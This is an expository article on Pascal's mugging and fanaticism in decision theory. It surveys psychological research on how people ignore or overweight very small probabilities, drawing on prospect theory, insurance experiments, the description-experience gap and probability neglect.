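# How People Respond to Tiny Chances of Enormous Payoffs

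## Pascal's mugging and the arithmetic of expected value

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Someone asks for a small payment now and promises a payoff so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify paying. The offer is an extreme case of a long shot, an option with a small chance of a very large payoff and otherwise little or nothing. Anyone who ranks options by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability seems bound to accept. Most philosophers who write about the case expect people to refuse, and many would refuse themselves.

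### A threat and an offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the blog post that named the problem, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The stranger's number, with four arrows, is far larger still.

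Yudkowsky was troubled that such a number could be written so briefly. He had in mind formal versions of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis loses probability with every extra bit needed to describe it. Adding another arrow takes only a few bits but enlarges the death toll beyond any physical comparison, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky posed this as a problem for an artificial intelligence, which might act on the calculation where a person would dismiss the threat. He had no satisfactory solution, and said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

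Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the threat into an offer, presented as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at perhaps 1 in 1,000. The mugger then promises 2,000 times the contents, but Pascal answers that he trusts the larger promise much less than the smaller one. The mugger next claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep *any* promise he might make that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days, 99 more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. The argument depends largely on the order of the questions, because Pascal has already committed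 to a probability and can no longer lower it as the promise grows.

Both stories descend from Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that one ought to believe in God, or try to, even if God's existence is very improbable. An introduction in The Philosophers' Magazine explains that if the reward is infinite, so is the expected value, no matter how small the chance of winning. The infinite reward makes the argument powerful but also opens it to objections. The possibility of a god who rewards only atheists would give atheism infinite expected value too, and the arithmetic doesn't rank one infinity above the other. Even tossing a coin to decide whether to believe has infinite expected value. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* credits this objection to Jeffrey, Duff and Hájek. Bostrom's Pascal raises doubts about infinity, and the mugger replies that his powers are "strictly finite".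 With finite payoffs, halving the probability halves the expected value, and the objections that rely on infinity no longer apply.

### Expected value, fanaticism and risk aversion

The expected value of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its value. For outcomes with values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Kosonen's introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates the problem with three charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity C has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, which gives 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 lives in expectation. Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, which also gives 10. By expected value, C and Z tie, and each is ten times as good as A. But C and Z would look very different to a donor. If a thousand donors each backed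 an independent attempt at C's gamble, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. Someone who had tried Z's gamble once a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 230 million of succeeding even once. A donor who chooses Z over A lets one person die and will almost certainly save nobody.

Fanaticism is the view that such a choice can nonetheless be the better one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it precisely: for every probability ε > 0, however small, and every finite value v, there is a finite V such that V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for sure. Anyone who ranks options by expected value must accept this, because εV exceeds v whenever V exceeds v/ε. At Charity Z's odds, any number of lives above 10²⁶ has a higher expected value than one certain life. But as Wilkinson stresses, a fanatic need not rank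 options by expected value, because fanaticism doesn't specify how large V has to be. Someone who demanded a payoff a million times larger than expected value requires would still be a fanatic.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, adds a mirror image called negative fanaticism, the view that any sure loss is better than a tiny chance of some sufficiently enormous loss. Yudkowsky's threat is an example of negative fanaticism, while Bostrom's offer is an example of the positive kind. Someone can reject fanaticism without holding that taking such gambles is always irrational. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes a middle position on which rationality requires neither the gamble nor the sure thing.

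Refusing a long shot can look like risk aversion, which is preferring a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. Risk-averse people often turn down gambles with a higher expected value too. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) describe a choice between $800 for sure and an 85% chance of $1,000. The gamble's expected value is 0.85 × $1,000 = $850, but a large majority takes the $800.

Risk aversion may explain why someone turns down Charity Z, but it need not protect them from the mugger. Suppose a person values saving n lives at √n, so each additional life adds less value than the one before. Charity C is then worth 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 and Charity Z about 3 × 10⁻¹³, both far below Charity A's value of 1, so this person refuses both gambles. Yet they would still accept a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving more than 10⁵² lives, and the mugger can promise that many as easily as 10²⁷. This person is still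 a fanatic, but one who requires a larger payoff. Lasting protection takes something like bounded value, a way of valuing outcomes that never exceeds some ceiling. If no outcome can be worth more than a million times as much as saving one life, then a 10⁻²⁶ chance of any outcome is worth at most 10⁻²⁰ times as much as saving one life. Kosonen points out, though, that a very high ceiling still allows choices that seem fanatical.

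A single refusal therefore reveals little. Someone who turns down an offer of 10²⁷ lives may reject fanaticism or may just require a larger payoff, and researchers could find out which only by making a series of offers with growing payoffs.

Some real projects resemble Charity Z, so the question has practical weight. Tarsney cites Bostrom's 2013 argument that, given how many people might live in the far future, cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point has a higher expected value than saving billions of lives today. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, disputes this comparison. It reserves "Pascal's mugging" for cases with both very high stakes and a very small probability, and likens work on extinction risk to the ordinary act of voting in an election.

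### Where a person can leave the calculation

Fanaticism is a claim about which option is better, but a person facing the mugger has to decide what to do. At least five things could stop them from concluding that they should pay. They may treat the probability as zero. They may feel the payoff as far smaller than it is. They may take in both numbers but never multiply them. They may not believe the promise, and so act on a different probability from the one in the story. Or they may hold a moral principle against the trade, whatever the numbers.

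Yudkowsky wondered whether he himself was ignoring small enough probabilities, whether he was dissatisfied with any plan that would most likely end in a loss, and whether he had an instinct against arguments that anybody could use on him. He also remarked that it did not *feel* as though 3↑↑↑↑3 lives were at stake.

People who reject the reasoning at any of these points all keep their money when given the original offer. Their choices should differ from one another when the offer changes.

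| Why the person refuses | If the probability rises | If the payoff rises | If a trusted speaker makes the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the probability as zero | Still refuses, up to a threshold; then starts to weigh the offer | No change below the threshold | No change at the same probability |
| Does not feel the payoff as that large | Steadily more willing | Little or no change | No change |
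| Does not multiply, and goes by the likeliest outcome | No change until success is likely | No change | No change |
| Does not believe the promise | Little change, since the person doubts the stated figure too | May become less willing | More willing |
| Holds a moral principle against the trade | Little change short of near-certainty | Little or no change | No change |

Raising the payoff, the mugger's only move, does little to distinguish the five explanations, because four of them predict that it will have almost no effect. Changing the probability is more informative. In Kosonen's series of charities, Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is also worth 10 lives in expectation. Someone who ignores only chances below one in a million has no reason to ignore this one and may well prefer it to Charity A, but someone who goes by the most likely outcome will stay with Charity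 A because B will probably save nobody.

Rounding to zero means treating a small positive probability as if the event could not happen, but whether a probability counts as small depends on how one describes the risk. The EA Forum entry gives the example of a 1-in-100 risk of catastrophe per century, which is the same risk as about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. A person who rounds to zero should ignore the risk per minute but worry about the risk per century. Tarsney makes a related point about voting. A voter who thinks about the odds of casting the deciding vote has a tiny probability to round to zero. If the same voter thinks instead about the candidate's chance of winning, there is no tiny probability to round, because that chance is somewhere near the middle and one more vote changes it only very slightly.

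A payoff may not count in full because of scope insensitivity, which means valuing a benefit or harm much the same when the number affected changes by a large factor. It may also not count in full because a person holds, perhaps as a considered view about what matters, that value has an upper limit. These look identical at very large numbers, since neither sort of person cares much whether the mugger promises 10²⁷ lives or 10⁵². They are easier to tell apart at smaller numbers, where someone whose limit is high should still care a great deal about the difference between a hundred lives and ten thousand, while a scope-insensitive person may not.

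People who don't multiply probabilities by payoffs may still hand over the money. Wilkinson cites research suggesting that many people decide based on the outcome they think will happen and ignore the odds of any other, which in the mugging means keeping the wallet. Others show probability neglect, reacting to how good or bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. A vivid enough threat could get them to pay.

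Disbelief is the only one of the five that can make refusal more likely as the promise grows. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way early in the dialogue, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that the mugger never objects. One way to test for disbelief is to take the stranger out of the story. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, in effect does this with a mugger who relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future rather than magic. A reader who still refuses must have some other reason. Researchers usually try to exclude disbelief from thought experiments and laboratory studies by telling people to take a stated probability as given. But people may substitute a lower figure, and then a refusal that looks like rounding the probability to zero comes from distrust.

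Moral principles can depend on features of a case that expected value leaves out. A donor who thinks it wrong to abandon someone they could certainly save may reject Charity Z, but that principle gives them no reason to refuse the mugger, who wants only five dollars. Other principles concern threats. According to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, committing in advance to ignore all blackmail gives someone a reason to refuse Yudkowsky's mugger but not Bostrom's, who threatens nobody.

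A person can have more than one of these reasons at once. If someone distrusts the stranger and also rounds the probability to zero, replacing the stranger with someone they trust will not change their answer, and an observer could wrongly conclude that trust never mattered.

### What people do, why they do it, and whether they are right

How many people refuse such gambles is an empirical question, but the answers in the philosophical papers come mostly from introspection. Tarsney describes a choice between a hundred years of good life for certain and a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of an even better life, with instant death otherwise. He thinks most of us will choose the certain option. He is very probably right, but this is an informed guess about a case in which the loser dies, and it may not hold for a gamble that costs five dollars.

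Why people refuse is a separate empirical question, which requires experiments that vary the probability, the payoff and the speaker. Whether they are right to refuse is a question for ethics and decision theory. Expected utility theory applies the same multiplication to a measure such as the √n above, instead of to value itself. Kahneman and Tversky presented *Prospect Theory*, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles, as a critique of expected utility theory as a *description* of behaviour. The fact that people depart from the theory does not show whether they ought to follow it.

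How far to trust a refusal depends partly on the reasons behind it. The EA Forum entry mentions a debunking argument, which holds that a judgment deserves less trust because of the process that produced it. According to this argument, human brains cannot adequately represent very large or very small numbers, so intuitions about such numbers are weak evidence. The argument has real force against someone who refuses because 10²⁷ lives feel much like a million, but hardly any against someone who refuses because strangers who promise the impossible are nearly always lying.

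The case is less clear when a habit matches a principle that philosophers defend. Kosonen lists both ignoring very small probabilities and capping value among the serious alternatives to fanaticism. A person who rounds a tiny probability to zero without noticing makes the same choices as a philosopher who has argued for a threshold. If the philosopher's argument is sound, those choices are right, though the person acting from habit may have made them by luck.

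## How people treat very small probabilities

People often either ignore very small probabilities or give them too much weight. Someone who rounds the probability to zero refuses to hand over their wallet to the mugger, while overweighting it gives a person even more reason to pay than expected value does. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky argued that both reactions occur because people struggle to understand extreme probabilities.

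Disaster researchers describe a similar split. In *High impact low probability events*, a review of 109 papers, McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues (2026) write that people often misjudge such events, either overestimating their frequency or dismissing them entirely. However, they cite only one earlier study for this and do not say who reacts in which way.

### Ignoring and overweighting in one theory

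Kahneman and Tversky divided a choice between gambles into two phases. In the first, called editing, people simplify the options before weighing them. They code each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, usually what they have now. They cancel whatever the options have in common, and they round awkward numbers, so that a 49% chance of $101 becomes an even chance of $100. They may also round the probability of an extremely unlikely outcome to zero and so ignore it.

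In the second phase, evaluation, the person compares what is left. They multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which measures how much the outcome's probability counts in the choice. For small probabilities, the weight is larger than the probability. The theory therefore predicts that a 1-in-1,000 chance will count for nothing if the person drops it during editing, and for more than 1 in 1,000 if they keep it.

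Kahneman and Tversky did not say how small a probability must be before people ignore it, or which people will. Their theory therefore does not predict whether a given person will pay the mugger or refuse.

Overweighting a probability is different from overestimating it. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur, and found that they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Someone who overestimates deaths from a rare disease has a false belief that a table of statistics could correct. Overweighting can occur even when the person knows the odds. Participants in an experiment who are told that a chance is 1% may still choose as if it were 5%.

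### The weighting curve and its limits

In an experiment with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured how much weight people give to stated probabilities. Over three one-hour sessions, each student chose repeatedly between gambles and lists of sure amounts shown on a computer. These choices revealed the sure amount the student valued as much as each gamble. The probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%.

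The typical student valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at $10, five times its expected value of $2. The typical student also considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss was only $4. Of the 25 students, 22 took risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided risks when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. But one student chose like someone who ignored small probabilities, accepting the risk in only 16% of choices involving unlikely gains and in 80% of those involving unlikely losses.

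Each student received a flat $25 regardless of their answers. *Prospect Theory* had also relied on hypothetical choices, and acknowledged that this raises questions about how far the results generalise. It defended the method by arguing that laboratory gambles for real money usually involve small stakes and many repetitions of similar problems.

To summarise the students' choices, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula, known as a probability weighting function:

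w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Here p is the stated probability, w(p) is the weight it receives, and g controls how far the two differ. If g is 1, they are equal. The median estimate of g was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At these values, w(p) is greater than p when p is small and less than p when p is moderate or large.

A 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.055, so it counts as if it were 5.5%. The calculation starts by raising 0.01 and 0.99 to the power 0.61, which gives 0.0603 and 0.9939. Their sum, 1.0542, becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61, and dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives the weight. The same steps give a one-in-a-million chance a weight of about 0.00022, which is about 220 times the true probability.

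The exaggeration grows as the probability shrinks. When p is tiny, the formula's denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is close to p^0.61 and exceeds the true probability by a factor of about 1/p^0.39. At 1 in 10 quadrillion, the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger, the factor is about 1.7 million. If the formula holds for probabilities this small, ordinary people should be far easier to mug than someone who calculates expected value.

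There is little reason to take the fitted weighting curve at face value for very small probabilities, because the data stop well before them. The smallest chance any student saw was 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%. They warned that people may greatly overweight a probability close to zero or neglect it altogether. *Rediscovering Risk*, an article on the same research, says more bluntly that near zero and one "all bets are off".

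A second curve shows how much the extrapolation depends on the choice of formula. Goyal and Miyapuram (2019), in *Feedback Influences Discriminability and Attractiveness Components of Probability Weighting in Descriptive Choice*, gave Tversky and Kahneman's gambles to 24 university students in India, with prizes in rupees. The students took risks in 70% of choices involving unlikely gains but only 24% of those involving unlikely losses, which replicates the original pattern. Goyal and Miyapuram summarised the results with a different formula, w(p) = dp^g / (dp^g + (1 − p)^g), and estimated g at 0.35 and d at 0.44 for gains. The two formulas give the following weights for the same probabilities.

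| Stated probability of a gain | Weight on Tversky and Kahneman's curve | Weight on Goyal and Miyapuram's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 290 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 5.8 billion | 1 in 900,000 |

The curves nearly coincide at 5%, but they differ by a factor of 16 at one in a million and by a factor of about 6,000 at the odds in Bostrom's story. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the two groups of students, but neither group made any choices that could show which curve is more accurate at such odds. Both formulas also give every probability above zero a positive weight, so neither can represent a person who drops the outcome during editing.

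### Insurance against rare losses

Insurance decisions can show whether people round a small probability down to zero or overweight it. Someone who rounds it down should pay nothing to insure against a rare loss, while someone who overweights it should pay more than the expected loss.

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found signs that people round very small probabilities to zero. They asked people to imagine drawing a ball from each of several urns of 1,000 balls each. Drawing a blue ball meant losing points, but people could insure against the loss for a premium of one point. One urn had a single blue ball that carried a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls that each carried a loss of 4 points. The expected loss for every urn was one point, equal to the premium. People bought more insurance against the likely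 small losses than against the unlikely large ones, although standard economic theory predicts the opposite for anyone who dislikes risk.

Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, report the same result in two further kinds of experiment. In one, the premium was above or below the expected loss. In the other, a five-hour computer game, players ran a farm, chose crops and fertilisers, and decided each year which natural hazards to insure against. Their pay depended on how well their farms did, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

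Slovic and colleagues considered two explanations for why people leave rare losses uninsured. One is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. The other is that each extra point lost hurts less than the one before. If so, losing 1,000 points is less than 1,000 times as bad as losing one, and a one-point premium is too much to pay to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000. A person could therefore leave the rare loss uninsured without treating its probability as zero.

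People's own explanations are also mixed. Participants told Kunreuther and Slovic that they were not inclined to worry about unlikely hazards. The researchers thought this understandable, since people have only a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not function if they attended to every remote threat. But participants also saw insurance as an investment, and felt they got more for their money from a policy that paid out often. Someone who sees insurance this way may turn down flood insurance while fully accepting that a flood could happen.

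Later experimenters could not reliably reproduce the preference. *To Insure or not to Insure?* (Theil, 2000) reviews the attempts. Hershey and Schoemaker used similar problems in 1980, with money instead of points, and found that people preferred to insure against the rare, large losses. Loubergé and Outreville found the same in 1994 when they presented the questions one at a time in mixed order. When they grouped the questions as Slovic and colleagues had, between 40% and 60% of participants bought insurance whatever the probability.

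Theil then ran his own version with 118 students in Vienna. He dropped the urns and stated each probability as a number of losses per thousand, as insurers often do. At a fair price, 59.8% of students wanted insurance against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 units of currency, but only 28.2% wanted it against a 1-in-4 chance of losing 400. After pooling his results with those of two earlier studies, 491 people in all, he concluded that the original preference was an artefact of how the experimenters had presented probabilities and losses.

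Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009) disputed the common belief that people underinsure against disasters because such events are unlikely. In their experiment, people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss and the relative price of insurance stayed the same. They argued that if homeowners do underinsure against catastrophes, the reason must be something other than the low probability.

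These reversals are evidence that people don't generally ignore small chances, but they don't establish that people overweight them. In all these experiments the expected loss stays constant, so the less likely a loss is, the larger it must be. Theil's students may have bought insurance because 100,000 was a frightening sum, without giving the 1-in-1,000 chance too much weight. To isolate the effect of probability, an experiment must keep the loss the same while changing the probability.

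In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance against a fixed loss of $4 at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, the expected loss was four cents, and the bids split into two clusters, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding far more than four cents. In a second experiment, they kept the probability at 1% and raised the loss to $40, which made the expected loss 40 cents. The bids split in the same way, and the split persisted over 50 rounds.

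This is the clearest evidence that people both ignore and overweight small probabilities, and it shows how an average can mislead. Suppose that five people bid nothing against an expected loss of 40 cents and five bid $4. Their average bid is $2, five times the expected loss, so a researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people overweight small probabilities, even though half of them ignored the risk completely. A single weighting curve fitted to a whole group can hide the same kind of division.

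People could also learn less from the 50 rounds than it might seem. If a loss has a 1% chance in each round, there is about a 61% chance of going 50 rounds without one. A person who bid nothing could easily finish the experiment believing they had been right.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether uninsured people have rounded a probability to zero. Kunreuther and Slovic describe interviews with 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. Many did not know that they could buy insurance or misunderstood its terms, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it might do. A large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid after a disaster. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001) suggest in *Ignoring Disaster* that people may fail to insure because finding out about policies and probabilities takes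 time and effort. If so, they never learn the small probability and therefore can't have rounded it to zero.

One laboratory finding does fit the idea that people ignore probabilities below a threshold. Kunreuther and Slovic report that people are more willing to insure against a risk when it is described over a longer period. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years. A person who ignores chances as small as 1% may still notice one of 22%. A mugger who makes a single promise can't make its probability look larger this way, because he will keep or break it only once.

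### Description and experience

Participants in these studies mostly read the odds as numbers, and people who do so tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are. People who learn the odds from experience tend to give rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap, and Nie, Hu and colleagues (2024) review research on it in *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*. In a typical experiment, one group reads an option's prize and the probability of winning it, while another group sees only two unlabelled buttons and learns what they pay by pressing them.

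Part of the explanation is that people take small samples. According to Nie and colleagues, participants who can stop whenever they like try each option only about 5 to 10 times. Someone who samples a 1-in-20 event ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. The other 40% see it at least once and so may overestimate how common it is. Most people never see the event, so they choose as if it did not exist.

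Small samples don't explain the whole gap, since it remains when researchers make sure that everyone sees each outcome exactly as often as its probability implies. Nie and colleagues suspected that people also store the two kinds of information differently. They had 60 students either read about gambles or sample them, then asked for the chance of winning both as a percentage and as a number of wins, and measured errors relative to the true value. Students who had read the odds were almost perfectly accurate in both formats when the probability was small. Students who had sampled the gambles were more accurate with counts than with percentages, which suggests that they remembered something like "two wins out of ten" and had never worked out a probability. However, the study's "small" probabilities went up to 25%, so it doesn't directly test how people treat odds like one in a million.

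Experience can change people's choices even when they know the exact odds. In a second study, Goyal and Miyapuram gave 24 other students the same gambles, with the odds stated, but also showed them the results of their choices. These students became cautious about unlikely gains and willing to risk unlikely losses, the reverse of what the first group had done. After repeatedly seeing the rare outcome fail to occur, they gave its probability too little weight.

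Marchiori and Aharon (2015), in *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*, write that people who have learned from feedback behave as if "it won't happen to me". They point out that this leaves researchers unable to say whether people will insure against a natural disaster when they know both its probability and their own history with it. Models based on described gambles predict that people will pay a premium equal to the expected loss, while models based on experience predict that they won't. Marchiori and Aharon favour an explanation covering both cases, in which people rely on a few remembered experiences, sometimes from situations that only resemble the present one.

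The mugger's offer is a decision from description, because nobody can sample a 1-in-10-quadrillion event often enough to see it. From the laboratory gap alone, we would expect people to overweight his chance of telling the truth. But if Marchiori and Aharon are right, a person may also recall other strangers who wanted money and promised something in return. If none of them delivered, the person may give the mugger's promise no weight, whatever the stated probability.

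### Telling one tiny probability from another

Rounding and overweighting both describe what people do with a probability they have grasped. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) examined whether people grasp very small probabilities at all. The researchers told people that a chemical plant had an annual chance of a fatal accident of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. People who saw only one of these figures judged the plant about equally risky whichever it was, despite the hundredfold range. People distinguished the risks better when the researchers gave them a good deal of context, such as comparisons with accidents they could picture.

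Anyone who saw 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million side by side would know which was larger, but people seem to lack a sense of how large either one is on its own. This differs from rounding to zero, because someone can consider the plant somewhat dangerous and still give it the same rating at all three probabilities. It also conflicts with the weighting curve. If Tversky and Kahneman's formula for gains is extended to such small numbers, it gives 1 in 100,000 about 17 times the weight of 1 in 10 million, and their formula for losses would separate the two even more. People's ratings showed no such difference. However, they were rating danger rather than making choices, and they might have distinguished more between the probabilities if they had been deciding where to live.

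Readers of Bostrom's dialogue are in much the same position as people who see a single figure for the chemical plant. They see a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion with nothing to compare it to, and they might have reacted the same way to 1 in 10 billion. If so, their refusal is little evidence of how small a chance has to be before they would refuse.

*Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a post on the EA Forum, describes several findings about small probabilities that Wilkinson uses to defend fanaticism. In one study, mock jurors weighing fingerprint evidence were just as likely to convict when it had a 1-in-100 chance of being a false positive as when the chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

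How badly the jurors reasoned depends on what else they knew. Suppose that any of 1,001 people could have committed the crime, that the culprit's fingerprint is certain to match, and that there is no other evidence. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 100, about ten of the 1,000 innocent people would also match, so a defendant who matches has only about a 1-in-11 chance of being guilty. If the rate is 1 in a million, the chance of guilt is about 99.9%. Jurors who convict equally often in these two cases have made a serious mistake. But if other evidence had already made guilt almost certain, all three rates could justify the same verdict, and equal conviction rates would not show that jurors had ignored the numbers.

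Other mock jurors have responded to probabilities. *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2017) describes a 1992 study by Wells in which people were very reluctant to find someone liable on statistics alone, even when the statistics were stronger than testimony they would accept. A 1996 follow-up by Wright and colleagues found that people became significantly more willing to find liability as the statistical evidence grew much stronger. This would not happen if people were generally unable to use probabilities in court.

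Wilkinson also oversimplifies the insurance evidence. The *Summary* quotes him as writing that McClelland and colleagues' participants were unwilling to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Some did bid nothing, but others bid much more than the expected loss. The largest loss at stake was only $40. The experiment supports his point that people handle small probabilities badly, but not the narrower claim that they treat them as zero.

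### Knowing that a ticket will lose

Most people don't say they know a lottery ticket will lose, though they should if they round tiny probabilities to zero. Ebert and colleagues report experiments by Turri and Friedman in which about 90% of people denied that someone can know from the odds alone that a ticket has lost, but about 80% said that the person would be justified in believing it. People apparently accept that the ticket has almost certainly lost while keeping open the possibility that it has won.

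In their own survey, Ebert and colleagues compared odds with other kinds of evidence. After exclusions, 269 people read about Harry, who has one lottery ticket and believes it has lost. In one version, he has missed the draw and knows only that the chance of winning is 1 in 14 million. In another, he has watched the evening news, and the numbers announced do not match his. A third version adds that a statistician puts the chance of the newsreader announcing the wrong results at 1 in a million.

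When Harry had only the odds, 83% of answers were that he was justified in believing his ticket had lost, and this rose to 96% when he had seen the news. Confidence differed more sharply, since 85% of the people who thought he was justified were totally confident in their answer when he had seen the news, compared with 44% when he had only the odds. The third version mentioned a 1-in-a-million risk that the newsreader had misread the numbers. Even with that risk, the news is much better evidence than the odds, because Harry's belief is false only if the newsreader got the numbers wrong and his ticket matched the true ones, and the chance of both is about 1 in 14 trillion. Yet 89% of answers to this version were that he was justified, and only 52% of the people who thought so were totally confident. The 89% is significantly lower than the 96% for the news alone, but only marginally different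 from the 83% for the odds alone.

Some respondents first considered whether Harry was justified in believing that the ticket had *very likely* lost. For each of the three kinds of evidence, 94% said he was. The type of evidence mattered only when Harry simply believed that the ticket had lost.

These results suggest that people more readily ignore a small chance of error when nobody describes it as a chance. Few viewers wonder whether a newsreader has misread the numbers until someone calculates how likely that is. Pascal, too, might have simply dismissed the mugger as a liar if the mugger had not asked him for a number.

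But asking people what they know does not measure how they act. Someone who would not claim to know that their lottery ticket has lost may still throw it away without checking the numbers.

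## How strong feelings make people ignore probability

Probability neglect has the opposite effect to rounding a small probability to zero. Someone who neglects probability reacts mainly to the outcome, so they treat a one-in-a-million catastrophe almost as seriously as a likely one.

In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that people are especially prone to ignore probability when their emotions are strong. They picture the worst outcome and act on the fear it causes. The odds have little influence because they don't change the picture. Someone who imagines a plane crash imagines the same crash whether its probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

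Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues had proposed a general account of this kind in *Risk as Feelings* (2001). They distinguished anticipated emotions, which people expect to feel later, from anticipatory emotions, such as fear and dread, which people feel while deciding. An expected value calculation can easily include an anticipated emotion such as regret as part of the outcome, multiplied by its probability. Fear is harder to include because a person feels it now, whether or not the outcome ever happens.

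Acting on fear isn't always a mistake. Sunstein describes people who accept that the risk of flying is extremely small but refuse to fly because they don't want to feel anxious. They would almost certainly feel anxious if they flew, so staying at home may be reasonable.

### Cash, a kiss and an electric shock

The best-known experiments on the subject are by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. In one, participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and said how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Others imagined a chance of losing $20. Different people saw different probabilities. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, give the median prices:

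| Outcome to avoid | Price at a 1% chance | Price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who multiplied probability by value would pay about 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a bad outcome as to avoid a 1% chance. People would pay 18 times as much when the outcome was a cash penalty, but less than one and a half times as much when it was a shock. The $1 they would pay to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 is five times the expected loss, which is roughly what Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve predicts. The $7 they would pay to avoid a 1% chance of a shock is far more than the curve predicts. The median price to avoid a certain shock was only $19.86, so people treated the 1% chance as if it were about 35%.

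People did not ignore probability completely, since they would pay almost twice as much to avoid a certain shock as to avoid a 99% chance of one. Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation allows for this. They proposed that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people care a great deal about whether it is impossible, possible or certain, and much less about differences in probability between those points.

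Psychologists disagree about whether strong feelings make people ignore probability or only distort the weight they give it. This matters for the mugging because, if feelings only distort the weights, the amount people will pay may still shrink towards nothing as the odds get worse. If people ignore the odds, they should pay about $7 to avoid the shock however unlikely it is. We can't tell which happens at one in a million from prices at 1%, 99% and 100%.

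Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested a pleasant outcome by asking 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss. When each prize had a 1% chance, 70% did. Standard theories don't allow this reversal. If p is the chance of winning either prize, the choice under expected utility theory depends on whether p × (value of the kiss) is greater than p × (value of $50), and p cancels. Replacing p with a decision weight changes nothing, as long as both prizes get the same weight. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that feelings have more influence on choices when the outcomes are uncertain.

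The result came from two groups of only 20 people: 14 chose the kiss at a 1% chance, and 7 chose it when it was certain. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) gave the same choice to 7,218 people in many countries as part of *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 published psychology studies. This time 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% at a 1% chance, a small difference in the opposite direction. An online atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists no other attempt to repeat the work.

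This is strong evidence against the original finding about the kiss. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock experiment, so people may still neglect the odds of something they fear. But the kiss and shock experiments tested the same theory, and its failure in the larger test is a reason to trust the shock result less.

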